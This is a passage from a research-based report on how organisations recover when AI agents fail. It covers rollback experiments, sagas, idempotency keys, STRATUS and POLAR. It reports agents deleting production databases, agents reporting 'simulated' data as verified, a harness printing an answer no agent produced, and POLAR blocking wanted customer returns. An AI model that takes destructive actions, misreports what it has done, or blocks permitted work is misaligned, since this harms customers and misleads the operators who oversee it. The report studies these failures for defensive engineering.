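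The last fallback is to return the work to people, who may be too few or out of practice. If an agent handles 95% of 2,000 insurance claims a day, staff handle the other 100. If the agent stops, they face 20 times their usual work, including kinds of claim they have not handled for months. Regularly sending them a share of ordinary claims keeps them in practice, but it reduces the savings and does not fix the staff shortage.

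AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* recommends written procedures that staff can follow without any of the agents' systems, and regular drills to test them. It warns of emergency instructions stored in the system that has failed, and of contact lists naming people who have left. Drills should also cover how staff keep track of the incident. Microsoft's engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 Teams chats, and one of the company's vice-presidents described the response as a "fog of war".

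### Withdrawn customer-service agents

Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) describes a survey of 2,527 business decision-makers in 10 countries. Of the organisations that had deployed agents to communicate with customers, 74% had shut one down or rolled it back. The most common reasons were exposure of customers' data (31%), false statements by the agent (22%) and inadequate records of what it had done (16%).

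Sinch, which commissioned the survey and sells communications infrastructure, concludes that poor infrastructure is the underlying problem. Its evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between respondents' satisfaction with their infrastructure and their confidence in their agents. Both measures are opinions from the same people, and Sinch itself reports that confident companies do not have fewer failures.

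Sinch's (2026) press release applied the 74% figure to "enterprises" in general, but it may cover only the 62% of respondents who had a live agent. If so, it amounts to about 46% of everyone surveyed.

Of the organisations that described their controls as fully mature, 81% had withdrawn an agent, seven points above the average. In ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*, a Sinch executive said these companies see failures sooner because they monitor better. That is plausible, but some may have built their controls after a failure, and others may run more agents. Location could matter too, since the share was 63% in Sinch's North American results and 83% in its Asia-Pacific results, a much wider gap.

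A high withdrawal rate is not necessarily bad. A company that notices its agent exposing customers' data and switches it off the same day has failed more safely than one that never finds out. The time each faulty agent ran and the number of customers it affected would be more useful measures.

The consequence of withdrawing an agent that survey respondents named most often, at 35%, was a surge in work for human support staff. A company can estimate that surge before it deploys an agent by multiplying the number of enquiries the agent will handle in its busiest hour by the time a person needs for each. For 600 enquiries at six minutes each, it would need 60 people working at once. If it has only 15, three-quarters of those customers will have to wait, and the company should decide in advance which ones.

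## Returning an agent to an earlier state: what the experiments show

Handing an agent's work to people is expensive, so an organisation may prefer to return the agent to a point before its mistake and let it try again. Experiments published in August and September 2026 suggest that many tasks that would otherwise fail then succeed, if the agent's files are restored along with its context and the agent keeps a note of what went wrong. The failed runs in Wang and colleagues' November study suggest that restoring the agent's own state would often not be enough.

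### One rewind, step by step

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested software that lets an agent undo its own steps. The software saves a checkpoint each time the language model is about to make a decision. Each checkpoint contains the agent's context, including its instructions, earlier messages and tool call results, and the state of the files in its working folder at that moment.

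One test task concerned Astropy, a software library for astronomers. The agent had to repair the code that reads image files and then build a catalogue of some images. Six of the files were malformed on purpose, and the agent had to leave them unchanged so that the repaired library would go on rejecting them. The run went as follows:

1. The agent repaired the library. At the checkpoint just before it built the catalogue, c held the record of the repair, and s held the repaired code and the six original files.
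2. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six files with valid images.
3. The agent decided to go back. AgentRewind listed the available checkpoints, with a summary of what the agent did after each. The agent chose the one just before the catalogue program and wrote a note about the damage the setting had caused.
4. AgentRewind ended the run, returned the files to s and the context to c, and added the note to the context.
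5. The agent ran the program again with the right setting and met all ten of the task's requirements.

AgentRewind returns an agent to a checkpoint by reading the results of its earlier steps from a log rather than repeating them, so a message sent before the checkpoint does not go out twice. It also keeps a record of each abandoned attempt, which investigators would need because the attempt is no longer in the agent's context.

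The researchers gave the same task to agents that could not rewind. One carried on after the mistake and made new malformed files, but their contents differed from the originals. It met nine of the ten requirements. Another started over after each failure. Each restart restored the original files but discarded the finished repairs, and the agent was still failing after 26 restarts.

### The MettleBench experiment

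To test rewinding more widely, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 software-engineering assignments adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each has 5 to 12 requirements in a fixed order. When the agent submits its work, a checking program describes the first unmet requirement and keeps the rest hidden. The agent can keep trying until it fails the same requirement five times in a row.

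An agent succeeds if it meets every requirement. Checklist progress is the share of requirements it meets before the first one it fails. If it meets the first six of eight requirements, fails the seventh and meets the eighth, its checklist progress is 75%.

The researchers compared AgentRewind with three other strategies. Under Continue, the agent carries on from where it is. Under Restart, it begins again with the original files and a record of its earlier failures. Safety Review works like Continue, but a small separate model checks each action and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. The table gives averages over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

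| Strategy | GPT-5.4: success | GPT-5.4: progress | GPT-5.4 mini: success | GPT-5.4 mini: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% ± 2.1 | 81.4% ± 1.0 | 33.7% ± 0.7 | 64.6% ± 1.1 |
| Restart | 78.0% ± 2.4 | 88.8% ± 1.2 | 43.1% ± 1.4 | 64.5% ± 1.3 |
| Safety Review | 34.1% ± 1.2 | 54.4% ± 2.1 | 36.2% ± 1.9 | 64.5% ± 0.8 |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% ± 1.2 | 94.3% ± 0.5 | 51.2% ± 4.2 | 73.5% ± 3.0 |

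With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind completed about 72 of the 82 tasks, compared with 64 for Restart and 51 for Continue. It also did better than Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest of seven models under Continue, which completed 73%. After the researchers corrected for making twelve comparisons, all were statistically significant except AgentRewind's lead over Restart in completed tasks with GPT-5.4 mini.

It is harder to tell how much work the improvement took. Under Continue, an average run took about 50 model and tool calls with GPT-5.4 and 72 with GPT-5.4 mini. Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on steps, time or tokens and give no totals for the other strategies. Agents that could rewind kept improving after agents under Continue had stopped, so part of the gain may come from extra work.

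Another of their experiments suggests that extra work is not the whole explanation. They took 50 runs that had got stuck under Continue and made two identical copies of each. Both copies received a prompt to try a different approach, but only one could rewind. The copies that could rewind completed 30% of the tasks, and the others completed 8%.

The gain was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers built. AgentRewind completed 83.1% of the 89 tasks and Continue 78.7%, a difference of about four tasks. Continue had less room for improvement there, but MettleBench also suits rewinding particularly well because many of its assignments involve operations that the usual tools cannot reverse. In one, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a code repository's history and recover colleagues' lost work. Removing the passwords first permanently deletes that work. Every assignment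 can be solved without rewinding, which the researchers checked by running such a solution for each.

### Why the files, the context and the note all matter

Zhuang and colleagues also ran versions of AgentRewind with one part missing, all with GPT-5.4.

| What happened at each rewind | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files and context restored, note added | 87.8% |
| Files restored and note added, context left as it was | 65.9% |
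| Files and context restored, no note | 51.2% |
| Context restored and note added, files left as they were | 43.9% |
| No rewinding (Continue) | 62.2% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than not rewinding. When only the context goes back, the agent resumes with a record of its files that no longer matches the folder. In the Astropy task, its context would have described six files as malformed when they had since become valid images.

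The version without a note probably did badly because the agent repeated its mistakes. The researchers had set the model to choose the most likely next word every time. If the context and files are exactly as they were before a mistake, a model set this way will often make the same mistake again.

### What lies outside the checkpoint

AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's working folder. It does not undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes in programs running elsewhere, so it could not take back a sent email or restore a hosted database like the one Replit's agent deleted.

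Even inside the folder, AgentRewind does not restore secrets, some settings files or most file permissions. If the top level of the folder is a code repository, a rewind restores the files but not the repository's history. Only two of the 82 test tasks had this arrangement, but programmers often work this way. An organisation that adopts such a tool should therefore test it on its own folders by making a change of each kind and checking whether a rewind reverses it.

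### When to review and what to remember

In AgentRewind, the agent decides when to go back, so an agent that does not recognise its mistake will carry on. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, added a reviewer, which is a separate call to the same language model. The agent can request a rollback, but the reviewer decides whether to grant it. The reviewer also examines the run on a schedule, whether or not the agent has asked, and gives it an urgency score from 0 to 1. The score sets the time until the next scheduled review:

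steps until next review = 4 + 4 × (1 − urgency)

A run with an urgency of 0.75 gets another review after five steps, and one with an urgency of 0 gets another after eight. In one test, an agent tried several ways to open a spreadsheet with tools that were not installed, and never asked to go back to an earlier state. A scheduled review showed that the agent was learning nothing new and sent it back. The agent then found a method that needed no extra tools.

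If the reviewer orders a rollback, the model first finds the part of the run that probably contains the cause of the failure. Within that part, it chooses the latest checkpoint from which the same failure should not recur, to keep as much good work as possible.

The system keeps its memory after a rollback. The memory holds the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the latest one failed. It leaves out the agent's current situation, because a statement such as "I am holding the key" may become false once the environment is restored to an earlier state. In a simulated household, an agent was supposed to put a soap bottle on the toilet but put a spray bottle there instead. After the rollback, its memory still listed what it had seen in three cabinets, so it searched the countertop and found the soap bottle.

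Yu and colleagues tested the method on household tasks, simulated science experiments, and questions that require web searches and file handling. Every method had the same step limits. The table gives the average success rate across the three benchmarks.

| Model | No recovery method | Best of five other methods | Rollback with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 62.9% | 69.4% |
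| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 76.5% |

These are averages of three runs, with no spread given. The lead also depends on which methods are compared. In an additional test with Qwen3.8-27B, a combination of two older methods, one for rollback and one for reflection, reached 74.8%, less than two points behind.

The evidence fairly consistently suggests that rollback helps more when the agent remembers something from the failed attempt. With DeepSeek-V3, agents completed 67.9% of the science tasks with no recovery method, 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with reflection alone and 76.8% with both. The combination also did best with the other two models. This agrees with the AgentRewind result that restoring the files and context without a note is of little use.

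The evidence on when to review is weaker. On the same tasks, the agent succeeded 74.5% of the time with reviews at fixed intervals and 73.4% with reviews only at its own request. The full method succeeded on six more of the 271 tasks than fixed intervals did. Combining the agent's requests with fixed intervals did worst, at 69.0%, although it produced more reviews and rollbacks than the full method. More frequent intervention therefore does not seem to help by itself. With the weakest model, fixed and adaptive timing did about equally well.

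With DeepSeek-V3, the full method used about ten extra model calls and fewer than one rollback per science task. An organisation deploying it would have to weigh those extra calls against the failures they prevent.

### Faults that a restore brings back

One of Yu and colleagues' failed runs shows how a wrong note can make a correct rollback fail. The agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop, but it first picked up a hand towel, which filled its only hand. After that, every attempt to pick something up produced the message "Nothing happens." The reviewer attributed the failures to the objects, and the memory eventually listed the right cloth as something the agent could not pick up.

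The first rollbacks returned to points where the agent was still holding the towel. The fourth went back to a point where its hand was empty, but the agent immediately picked up the towel again. It used up its 100 steps after nine rollbacks, six of them to the same checkpoint.

The 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined suggest that faults like this are common. Faults typically entered early. In the 88 runs where the researchers could compare positions, the median distance from the fault to the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a run of 100 steps, a fault at the median position, step 18, would lead to a visible failure at about step 85. Returning the agent to a point before the fault would discard most of its work, including any sound work.

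Contrary evidence was present in 72% of the runs, and agents mostly ignored it. In 41 runs, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, checking a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the faulty state, and none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

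This helps explain why a restore would have been enough in only 35 of the runs. In most of the others, it could bring the fault back in one of several ways:

- A checkpoint saved after the agent made its plan contains the plan. At an earlier checkpoint, the same model has the same instructions and information, so it may well make the same plan again.
- If the task description was wrong from the start, every checkpoint contains the error. In about a fifth of the runs of one system, a managing agent had passed a garbled task to its team.
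- A stopping rule may be part of the harness, which a checkpoint of the agent does not change.

The researchers also found an unexpected fault in the harness. Of 58 runs of another system, 26 ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Restoring the agent to just before the crash would not repair the harness, and the same text might set off the filter again.

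Wang and colleagues listed the controls that could have both noticed and reached each error. An independent judge that reads the unused evidence would have covered 70 of the 95 runs, the most of any control. A clear statement of the task and its limits would have covered 64, and checking beliefs against the environment 41. They listed checkpoints for only one run, although a restore would have been enough in 35. The difference probably arises because a checkpoint cannot detect errors, so something else has to decide that the agent should go back.

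These are judgements about written records, because nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. Claude, the language model that annotated the runs, rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of them. In 59% of the runs that could be compared, it placed the fault within one step of the mistake that human annotators had called decisive. The human annotators were answering a slightly different question, so this is only a rough check. The tasks were mostly questions and programming exercises in sandboxes, which may not represent the work that companies give to agents.

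### When rewinding helps

The two studies measured different things, which helps reconcile their results. Zhuang and colleagues measured how many tasks agents completed when they could restore their files and context and carry a note back. Wang and colleagues judged whether a restore would have been enough by itself. The closest equivalent in the AgentRewind experiments is the version without a note, which completed fewer tasks than Continue. Both studies therefore suggest that a restore by itself often fails.

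The damage also differed. The fault first corrupted the agent's plan or its knowledge of the task in 71 of the 95 failed runs, and it first corrupted a file or something else in the environment in only two. In many MettleBench tasks, by contrast, a wrong command destroys a file that the agent needs later, and restoring files is the obvious remedy.

The experiments also differed in how failures were detected. The MettleBench checking program rejected incomplete work and reported to agents the first requirement they had not met. By contrast, most of the 95 runs ended with a wrong answer that the system delivered as final. An agent that believes its answer is right has no reason to rewind, and AgentRewind depends on outside checks to show that a run has stalled.

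Rewinding is therefore most promising for work such as programming, where automatic tests can reveal a mistake and most of the damage is in files. If a coding agent deletes a configuration file and the tests fail ten minutes later, it can go back to the checkpoint before the deletion with a note to leave that file alone. A mistake is harder to spot when a research agent assumes the wrong year in its plan, because its report may still read well. Somebody has to notice the wrong year and correct it in the instructions before the agent starts again.

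Even with good tests, rewinding often fails. In the experiment with 50 stuck runs, 35 still failed after the agent could rewind. An organisation should therefore limit the number of rewinds. A sensible rule would be to call a person when the agent returns to the same checkpoint for a third time. That person should also read the note, since a wrong one can mislead the agent on every later attempt.

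### Agents that remember between tasks

Restoring one run may not be enough for an agent that keeps memories between tasks. Suppose a help-desk agent wrongly records that customers may return goods after a year, and another program copies this into a summary that other agents read. Restoring the first agent's session leaves the summary in place. To remove the error, staff need a record of which stored items came from which, so they can withdraw everything derived from the false entry.

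*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information over time. Only 27 of them, about 6%, offer any form of rollback, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it.

These figures describe research papers rather than products, and the researchers do not claim to have found every relevant paper. Their search probably overstates how common rollback is, because they looked specifically for work on rollback, deletion and permissions. The 27 works also cover three different capabilities: restoring an agent's internal state, offsetting the completed steps of a half-finished task, and undoing effects on outside systems. Even fewer works may therefore offer any one of these.

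None of the 435 works reports how often agents recover after their stored information has been corrupted, how much good information they lose, or how much time and computing the recovery takes. Ding and colleagues propose measuring all three by deliberately adding false, outdated or incomplete entries to an agent's memory. The experiment with 50 stuck runs measured only how often agents recovered from their own dead ends, which is probably easier than recovering from a false memory that looks like any other memory.

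## Undoing changes to live systems and outside services

The rewinding experiments mostly restored files that nobody else was using. A live system is harder to restore because customers keep placing orders and sending messages after the mistake, and a plain restore deletes those too. An outside service, such as a card network, usually doesn't let its customers restore an earlier state. An organisation therefore needs ways to keep the good work done since the mistake and to offset any effects it can't undo.

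### Rewind, repair and replay

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email server that lets an operator undo a mistake without losing users' later work. The operator first rewinds all the stored data, including the operating system and the email software, to a moment before the mistake. She can then change anything to repair the cause of the problem. The system then replays what users have done since that moment on the repaired server.

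Suppose an administrator sets up a spam filter wrongly at 9 a.m., and it destroys good mail until noon. Restoring a backup from 8:59 would remove the bad filter but also lose three hours of mail. Replay then delivers those messages again, through the corrected filter.

Replay works because a program between the users and the server records each request before the server handles it. The program records what the user wanted, such as deleting a particular message, rather than the resulting change in the stored data, so the record is still right even if a faulty server handled the request wrongly. Requests that affect one another have to be replayed in their original order. Even in 2003, a single disk could hold days or weeks of these records.

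PocketOS's clients did something similar by hand when they rebuilt their lost bookings. If PocketOS had kept a log of booking requests where the agent could not delete it, a program could have replayed three months of bookings onto the old backup.

Replay can't change what people have already seen. During replay, a corrected spam filter may remove a message that somebody has already read. Brown and Patterson's software checks for such inconsistencies and runs a service-specific routine to compensate for them. Replay is riskier for a shop than for a mailbox because replaying an order could charge the customer's card again.

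### One order as a saga

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed a method for database work that cannot be rolled back as a whole. Its aim was to stop long jobs from holding up short ones. A saga splits a long job into smaller transactions, and other work can run between them. The database guarantees that either every transaction completes or compensating transactions amend the part that was done. However, other people can see and act on the results of early steps before the job has finished.

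Suppose a shop's agent handles an order for the last lamp in stock. It reserves the lamp, charges the customer's card £80 and tries to book a courier, but the courier company refuses because the address is outside its area. The agent's software then runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order, refunding the card and then releasing the lamp.

| Step | Compensation | After the courier's refusal |
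|---|---|---|
| Reserve the lamp | Release it | Reversed: the lamp is on sale again |
| Charge £80 | Refund £80 | Offset: the customer has the money back, but the statement shows both entries |
| Book the courier | Cancel the booking | Never took effect |
| Email the customer that the lamp is on its way | Send a correction | Never ran |

Some effects remain. The shop may have paid a card fee it cannot recover. Another shopper may have seen that the lamp was out of stock and bought one elsewhere. If the agent had sent the email before booking the courier, the false promise would also remain in the customer's inbox, and the shop could only send a correction. This is why Zhai and colleagues advise putting irreversible steps last.

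Undoing steps in reverse order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. If the customer cancels after the agent has booked the courier, the agent has to cancel the courier before it releases the lamp. Otherwise a second customer could buy the lamp just as the courier collects it for the first.

A refusal is also easier to handle than no reply. If the courier company's system doesn't answer, the agent can't tell whether a booking exists. Likewise, if the refund request gets no reply, sending it again might pay the customer twice, but giving up might leave them £80 short.

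### How a restored agent can charge twice

Payment services handle unanswered requests with an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to each request. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the earlier result instead of charging again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) shows that repeating a request under the same key until the service confirms it produces exactly one charge, whether or not the original request went through, provided that the service never carries out two requests with the same key.

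An ordinary program saves the key and sends an identical request. An agent may not, as in this sequence:

1. The agent charges £80 for the lamp, using a key that the harness computed from the text of the request.
2. The payment service takes the money, but the harness crashes before it saves the reply.
3. The harness restores a checkpoint from just before the charge.
4. The model writes the request again, with the description "desk lamp" instead of "lamp". The new text produces a new key.
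5. The payment service has no record of the new key, so it takes another £80.

Wang and colleagues describe this as one way agents make an old problem harder, and add that agent frameworks often keep no record of which actions have already taken effect. A refund offsets the second charge, but *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* still counts that charge as a duplicate because the customer paid twice.

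Before retrying a charge, the agent could check with the payment service whether it already exists. That works only if the answer is up to date. If the service's list of payments runs 30 seconds behind and the agent checks after five seconds, it finds nothing and charges again. Some services offer no way to check.

The harness can also cause steps to repeat. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tested version 1.15.2 of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, whose documentation states that a restored job will not rerun completed work. One step finished, the framework saved a checkpoint, and the next step failed. After the restore, the finished step ran again.

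Agents that can do a task often can't recover when something goes wrong partway through. *UndoBench* (2026) ran tasks in pairs, once normally and once with a fault. In the main test, agents completed the normal run in 2,406 of 2,880 pairs, but recovered from the fault in only 1,124 of those, or 47%. Knowing what has already happened seems to help. In a small scripted trial on two of the tasks, a query that checked whether a change had gone through prevented an unnecessary repeat in all 40 cases.

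### Recording effects outside the agent

A separate service can prevent double charging by keeping a record of charges that is unaffected when the agent is restored. Before sending a charge, the service records what it is for, such as "payment for order 1182", and a key that the service chooses. It then sends the request under that key and saves the reply. If the restored agent asks to charge for order 1182 again, the service finds the entry even if the model words the request differently. If the payment went through, the service returns the saved reply. If the outcome is unknown, it repeats the request under the original key.

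*Mnemosyne* (2026) describes software for checking AI-generated workflows. In one example, an agent tries to pay a hotel deposit of 250 a second time under a new key. The software rejects the payment or refers it for checking because it has already recorded the deposit for that booking.

Recovery records have to survive a crash. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) examined a harness that keeps these records in the same running program as the agent. When the researchers introduced a fault, the harness lost every session that the fault hit.

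The service also has to save the key, the cost and the result in a single operation. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that one draft protocol adds a payment to the total spent before it returns its reply. If the reply is lost and the sender tries again without a stable record, the protocol counts the payment twice. In another protocol, the ordinary web interface requires an idempotency key but the version for AI tools makes it optional, so an agent can send a valid request with no protection against a repeat.

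A record of past requests has limits, according to *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026). Matching requests by their content would catch most duplicates, but it could also block intended repeats. If a warehouse receives two deliveries of ten lamps, both additions to the stock count are correct. The record also doesn't prevent new mistakes, such as a restored agent refunding the wrong customer. The paper therefore recommends limiting what an agent may change during recovery and checking the result against the task, not just for repeats. It did not test either measure.

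Even with a complete record, one agent's changes can be hard to undo when several agents work at once. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier that every system the task touches would store. Software could then find all of the task's changes and reverse them, by restoring a snapshot where one exists and by compensation elsewhere. For data that several agents share, compensation can be safer than restoring a snapshot. Suppose one agent sells a lamp and lowers the stock from 10 to 9, then another agent sells one and lowers it to 8. Undoing the first sale by restoring the snapshot taken before it would set the stock to 10 and erase the second sale. Compensating by adding one lamp would set the stock to 9, which is correct.

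### STRATUS: undoing repairs that make things worse

Reversing an agent's work also requires deciding when to do it. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a system of agents that repair faults in cloud services without human help, with a fixed rule for when to undo a repair. One agent detects faults and another diagnoses them, and neither can change anything. A third makes repairs, and a fourth undoes them. Ordinary program code, not a language model, determines which agent runs next.

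STRATUS measures how bad the system's condition is with a single number:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, for example, a fault with five alerts, two broken commitments and two unhealthy machines has a severity of 5 + 4 + 6 = 15. Each repair then goes as follows:

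1. The repair agent records the system's state and severity.
2. It runs its planned commands, of which there can be at most 20.
3. If the system is still running and the severity is no higher than at the start, the changes stay.
4. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Severity can rise during a repair, because replacing a faulty program may mean shutting it down first. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, severity rises from 15 to 22 and then falls to 11, so the repair stays in place. In another, the agent installs a bad version, severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

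Severity after a finished repair therefore never exceeds its level when the fault was detected. Each repair either ends with severity no higher than when it began or leaves the system as it was, so a series of repairs can't raise severity either. The rule limits the damage but doesn't guarantee progress, since a repair that improves nothing can also be kept. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing restores the earlier state exactly. A third assumption, the limit of 20 commands, keeps each repair short.

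STRATUS undoes a repair using a stack, a list from which the latest entry comes off first. Each entry contains a change and the state it replaced. If the agent deletes a running copy of a program and then changes a service's settings twice, the undo agent reverses the second settings change, then the first, and then restores the deleted copy. STRATUS refuses commands that it cannot reverse, or replaces them with safer ones. When the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to backup storage instead.

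Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud faults, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Test | STRATUS | Best comparison agent with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab, 13 repair problems | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| ITBench, 18 repair problems | 50.0% | 9.2% |

The ITBench result is weaker evidence than it looks. In eight of its problems, the simulated fault disappeared when the failed component restarted, and STRATUS took advantage of this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix real faults, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware. With two weaker models, STRATUS solved only three of the 13 AIOpsLab problems.

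The best evidence for undoing comes from versions of STRATUS with parts removed, tested on the 13 AIOpsLab problems. With only one attempt at each problem, it solved two. When it could try again but not undo its failed attempts, it solved three. The full version solved nine. The full version also took less time, averaging about 14 minutes per problem compared with about 20 for the version without undo, so extra time does not explain the difference. Failed repairs apparently left the system in a state from which later repairs rarely worked. The sample is small, though, and none of the problems came from a live service.

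Evidence from live systems is generally scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (Balasubramanian, 2026) reviewed 1,794 studies of reliability and scalability, including work on agents that operate clouds. Of the 1,003 studies whose abstracts described how the researchers tested their ideas, only 16% used production data or live systems. The review lists dependable operation by agents among the main research gaps.

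### Planning the way back before acting

STRATUS builds its list of undo actions as it works. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies the saga to groups of agents, and its language model writes the compensations while planning the job. If a step fails, the software runs the compensations in reverse order. For the lamp order, the model would plan the refund before the agent charged the card. This approach suits outside services, which have no snapshot to restore. But a model that misunderstands the task may also write the wrong compensation.

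Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, go further by making a recovery path a condition of acting. For each tool that changes data, a person writes down which other tool would reverse it, under what conditions, and what would be lost. Before the agent uses the tool, POLAR searches this list for a sequence that would undo the action. It gives each step of the sequence a score between 0 and 1, and the lowest score counts for the whole:

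score of the path = lowest score of any step in it

An exact reversal scores close to 1. A compensation scores less, depending on what is lost, such as a cancellation fee. An action with no remedy, or with an effect outside the system, scores 0. POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.80 or has no complete path back. In the lamp order, it would allow the reservation, and also the charge if the refund scored 0.81. It would probably block the email, even though the customer is expecting one.

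Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Six models each attempted 50 tasks per field three times, with and without POLAR. The table shows the change in average task reward, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Field | Models that did better with POLAR | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | −0.119 to +0.182 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | −0.242 to +0.029 |
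| Telecoms | 3 of 6 | −0.060 to +0.053 |

POLAR helped weaker models with airline bookings but often made stronger models worse. The largest loss was in retail, where one model's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges there, which customers may well have wanted. The researchers also tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's approach, which improved results in seven of the 18 combinations of model and field, compared with eight for POLAR.

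Even the airline gains may have little to do with the recovery paths. In a separate test with one model, Kang and colleagues removed most of the list, so that POLAR refused nearly every action that would change data. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Stopping a weak model from changing anything may therefore work about as well. They also did not measure how much harm POLAR prevented in this test, or run the recovery paths to see whether they worked.

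Whether an action can be undone doesn't determine whether it is right. A customer who asks to return a lamp wants the return to happen, even if nobody can undo it. It seems better to treat a low reversibility score as a reason to ask someone than as a reason to refuse. POLAR has a setting that asks the user to confirm, but the researchers withheld its results because their records conflicted.

### Agents as first responders

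Some engineers want agents to respond first when a live system fails. Boris Tane, who has founded a company on this idea, argues that agents should investigate and repair what they can, and call a person only when stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases but to cause a new kind of incident in others, where an agent tries to fix a problem it can't solve and makes it worse. People join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done since. They may even have to work against the agent while it keeps trying. Hochstein thinks better models will make these incidents harder to handle, because their behaviour will be more complex and not necessarily more human.

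Hochstein's scenario is a prediction, but smaller versions have already happened. The PocketOS agent deleted a database while trying to fix a credential mismatch, and Kiro reportedly deleted a working environment when engineers let it resolve an issue. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review, cites a safety analysis which found that agents could lose track of the situation while a failure is spreading and issue commands that make it worse. The analysis does not show how often this happens.

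Brown and Patterson pointed out in *Rewind, Repair, Replay* that automation also leaves people with the hardest and most obscure problems, where they are most likely to make mistakes.

STRATUS's rule answers part of the objection. If the undo works, engineers find the original fault and a list of failed repairs, instead of a system the agent has made worse. But the rule depends on a correct measure of severity and on actions that STRATUS can fully undo.

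The severity formula counts alerts, broken commitments and unhealthy machines. Suppose a database fails and an agent replaces it with an empty one. The alerts stop, the machines are healthy and requests succeed, so severity falls to zero and the repair stays in place, even though the customers' orders are missing. STRATUS's safeguards might have moved the old data to backup storage, where engineers could still recover it, but the rule would not alert them to the loss.

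Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe a similar failure in software development. An agent made a data store six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test, but it no longer kept the data. The test values were predictable, so the program generated them again when asked. Krentsel and colleagues argue that no written requirements can cover everything people want from a system. An organisation can add the losses it cares about most, such as missing orders or failed payments, to the severity measure, but it will probably miss some.

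The measure can also be accurate but taken too early to show a problem. Microsoft's automatic failover in November 2026 caused no trouble for 15 hours, so a check made straight afterwards would have given no reason to undo it. Measuring for a day would catch more of these delayed failures, but by then other changes may depend on the repair, and undoing it could cause further harm.

STRATUS can undo changes to settings and programs more reliably than it can undo their consequences. If a change raises severity from 15 to 30 and undoing it brings severity back to 15, customers still lose service in the meantime and may lose orders. If Knight Capital's staff had reversed their mistaken rollback after a minute, the servers would have returned to their earlier state, but the trades made in that minute would have stood. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changes are hard to undo exactly when a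 system interacts with the outside world. Repairs to payment or messaging systems therefore need either a person's approval in advance or a record of their outside effects that staff can use to find and offset the damage.

The assumption that only one agent makes changes at a time can also easily fail during an incident. STRATUS prevents its own agents from working at the same time, but an engineer may be typing commands too. If she changes a setting after the repair agent has recorded the system's state, the undo agent may reverse her correction along with the agent's mistake. This is similar to the fight Hochstein imagines. Engineers should therefore use the agents' kill switch before starting their own repair.

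How early an agent should call a person depends on how much staff time the calls would take and how much harm its failed attempts could do. In more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems, STRATUS made at least one retry, and in more than 30% it made five or more. If the agent called someone at the first retry, it would call for most faults, and Tane's plan would save little work. Waiting for the fifth would cut the calls by more than half, but in the hardest cases the service would stay broken while the agent made five failed attempts. An early call makes sense for a payment system, where each attempt could cause irreversible losses, and a later one makes sense for an internal reporting tool.
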